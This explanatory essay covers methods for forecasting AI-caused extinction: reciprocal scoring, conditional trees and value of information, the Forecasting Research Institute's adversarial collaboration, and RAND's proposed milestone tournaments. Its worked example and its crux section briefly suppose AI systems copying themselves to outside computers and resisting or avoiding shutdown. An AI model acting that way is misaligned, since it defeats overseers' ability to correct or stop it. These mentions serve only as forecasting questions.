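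Private information is another difficulty. Someone who has read an obscure article may leave it out of their forecast because the other team probably hasn't seen it. The researchers propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that anyone could look up, but they help less with disagreements about how to weigh arguments that everybody has already read.

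### Evidence that reciprocal scoring works

In June 2021, the researchers recruited 1,284 people online and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly varied what participants had to do to win a $100 prize. A panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for an accuracy prize.

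The error score in the table is how many standard deviations a person's errors are above or below the random-draw group's average, so lower is better. All the medians are below zero because a few very bad forecasters raise that average.

| How people could win | People | Median error score | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Being close to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
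| Being close to the superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters, being close to the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well as people who tried to match reality. The first group did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61) on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates instead of only the middle one.

This is good evidence that the method makes people take a question seriously at a horizon of less than four weeks, but weaker evidence about questions with no outcome in sight. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review of such methods, points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separately recruited panel, which makes the experiment closer to "proxy scoring", where a trusted stand-in replaces the outcome. That panel was competing for accuracy on questions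 that were about to close, which no panel can do on questions about 2100.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted each other's estimates of US Covid deaths under 13 policy options. The teams converged, and the researchers say the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. Convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method rewards agreement.

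Both studies concern the quality of the forecasts a method produces and leave open whether the people who best predict others' forecasts are also the most accurate. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports evidence that they are at short range but says it is unclear whether this extends to long range. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that the approach would be worth using even if it only helped with planning one to five years ahead.

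### The people who predicted others best in 2022

Clancy relied partly on the finding that participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of extinction from all causes. Hadshar gives the figures for AI. The "top fifth" are the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, and a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Group | People | AI extinction by 2100 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
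|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts | about 30 | 3% | 12% |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 5 | 0.24% | 3% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction shrinks from 2.6 percentage points to 0.15 among those with the best reciprocal scores. Both top groups are below the superforecasters' overall median. If reciprocal scores track long-range accuracy, this is a substantial reason to prefer low forecasts. But the top expert group had only five people, so its median is one person's answer.

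Hadshar also objects that superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their scores may reflect that familiarity more than any insight into the future.

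Good scores could also be linked to low estimates without anyone having insight, because people often assume that others think roughly as they do. Suppose the median estimate is 0.4%. A person who believes 0.3% will probably guess the median well, while a person who believes 20% might guess 5% and score badly. Almost everyone whose view is far from 0.4% is above it, since a probability can't be below zero. Low estimates and good scores would then go together even if the true risk were 20%. The tournament found that strongly worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation but also fits Clancy's view that they understood their opponents less well.

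When the 2030 questions resolve, we will learn whether the people who best predicted others' forecasts in 2022 were also the most accurate eight years ahead. Until then, the lower estimates in the table show only what forecasters believed.

### Milestones and the value of information

Another approach is to ask about nearer events that should change the odds of a distant outcome. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events branching towards the outcome, with an estimate of how likely the outcome is if each event happens. A question's value of information is how much someone expects its answer to change their forecast of the outcome.

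A forecaster might give AI a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. An earlier milestone for judging that forecast could be whether an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and resist shutdown by 2030.

| Answer in 2030 | Forecaster's probability | Extinction estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 3% |
| No | 80% | 0.5% |

The two later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the current one, and they do: 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. If the average were higher or lower, the forecaster would already expect to move the estimate in that direction and should do so now.

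There are several ways to turn this into a number. A simple one is the expected improvement in the forecaster's Brier score on extinction. Without the milestone, the expected score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With it, the expected score is

0.2 × (0.03 × 0.97) + 0.8 × (0.005 × 0.995) = 0.0098

The improvement is 0.0001. Knowing for certain whether extinction will happen would improve the score by 0.0099, to zero, so the milestone provides about 1% of the largest possible improvement.

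A question about a dramatic event isn't necessarily valuable. If the forecaster gave the event a 1 in 10,000 chance and would raise their estimate to 50% after seeing it, the improvement would be about 0.000024. That is a quarter of the value of the first milestone, although the event would move the forecaster's estimate about 25 times as far.

### The conditional-trees study

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewers asked for the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then for events with at least a 10% chance that would significantly change that estimate. They usually worked through three successive dates. A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions with checkable criteria, and interviewees whose questions ranked among the most valuable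 received $1,000.

Eight highly skilled forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction risk. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones, and the new questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular questions for that period. The next table shows some of the highest-rated questions from each source.

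| Question | Source | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms or services, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in "superalignment" (controlling AI smarter than people) | Website | 0.28% |
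| A long-standing bet on computers passing a Turing test | Website | 0.27% |

The second question would resolve Yes if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

The method finds clearly better questions than popularity does, at least in the judgement of these eight people. But the best 2030 question in the table would remove less than 4% of their uncertainty about extinction. The most informative question overall has a 2050 deadline and describes a smaller version of the same catastrophe. Milestones generally have this problem, because events closely tied to the outcome tend to be rare or late.

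The ratings also depend on who gives them. The eight raters were relatively skeptical of AI risk, while 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%. Experts tended to value questions about whether AI systems have the goals their developers intend, while superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. McCaslin and colleagues say their samples are too small to be confident about this difference, and that the task was unusually hard and included snap judgements.

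A high value of information doesn't show that a milestone is linked to extinction. In the worked example, the forecaster's 3% and 0.5% are long-range forecasts that nobody can score. The researchers suggest following up in 2030 to see whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. That would test whether they are consistent, but they could be consistent and still wrong about what the milestone implies.

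### How much a near-term question can close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same idea in its 22-person follow-up project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting and discussion in spring 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

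The skeptics and the worried group looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best would close about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of opponents, or 5%. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, and the absence of such a finding would reassure the worried group. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes.

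A question can matter to both sides without narrowing their disagreement. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 percentage points. Each table row shows what the two would forecast after one possible answer to a milestone question.

| Case | Answer | Worried forecaster | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the milestone a 30% chance | Yes | 34% | 1.7% | 32.3 |
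| Both give the milestone a 30% chance | No | 14% | 0.7% | 13.3 |
| Worried forecaster says 60%, skeptic says 10% | Yes | 24% | 5.5% | 18.5 |
| Worried forecaster says 60%, skeptic says 10% | No | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 |

When they agree about the milestone, the expected gap after it resolves is 0.3 × 32.3 + 0.7 × 13.3 = 19 points, the same as before. This happens whenever two people give a milestone the same probability and neither would move past the other, because each person's later estimates must average to their current one. They also get the same Brier score on the milestone whatever the answer. When they disagree about it, the gap shrinks after either answer, and one of them gets a much better score.

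Near-term milestones are therefore useful only if the two sides forecast them differently, but the institute found that differences over indicators resolving by 2030 explained little of the dispute. The sides differed much more about later events. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among worried participants and 2450 among skeptics.

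The project also bears on reciprocal scoring. The institute judged that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, yet the two sides barely converged, so summarising an opponent's view well doesn't show who is right. (A commenter on the post objected that the skeptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.) Both groups also said that seeing their peers change their minds would be highly informative. Updating on peers makes sense for any one person, but a consensus could then spread with little new evidence, and reciprocal scoring would reward people for following it.

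Most of the project's questions will resolve in 2030, and the results will show which side forecast the decade better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much those results should affect trust in either side's forecast for 2100.

### Frequent tournaments on AI

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, proposes frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It treats extending track-record methods to longer horizons as an open problem.

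Repeated tournaments like this could show whether the same people keep forecasting AI best, and whether superforecasters chosen for their geopolitical forecasting beat AI researchers on AI. Four surprising results from 2022 can't settle these questions.

If people forecast the same milestones six, 12 and 24 months ahead, the organisers could measure whether the leaders' advantage shrinks at longer ranges. A shrinking advantage would be an early warning that others might overtake them further out. But an advantage that held steady out to two years could still reverse by year ten.

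Running rounds more often may add less information than expected, because questions about AI benchmarks all depend heavily on the general pace of progress. If the luck on any two questions has a correlation of 0.2, which is a guess, then 100 questions in one round carry about as much information as five independent ones. If each of those five is as informative as a question in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, scores from the round would have a reliability of only about 0.23. Four rounds would raise it to about 0.55, but only if their surprises were unrelated. Rounds a month apart would mostly repeat the same surprise, so four rounds spread over several years would add much more information.

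According to the RAND review, leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum. On a 24-month question about such a benchmark, most forecasters may correctly predict a score near the top, in which case the result won't show which of them are better forecasters.

A milestone tournament can't by itself test whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions, because it produces only short-range scores. It could produce half of the necessary data if the same people also answered some ten-year questions in each round. A tournament that started in 2027 would then have its first long-range results in 2037. According to the review, some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. If they are right, a two-year forecast covers much of the time until then, and short-range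 skill would be directly relevant to predicting when it arrives. Short-range skill would still be weak evidence of accuracy about what happens afterwards, which is where the two groups in the 2022 tournament mainly disagreed.

Milestones can also be useful without ranking forecasters. The RAND review recommends that governments decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans. Its examples include AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research. A government could act on either event without knowing which forecasters had predicted it.
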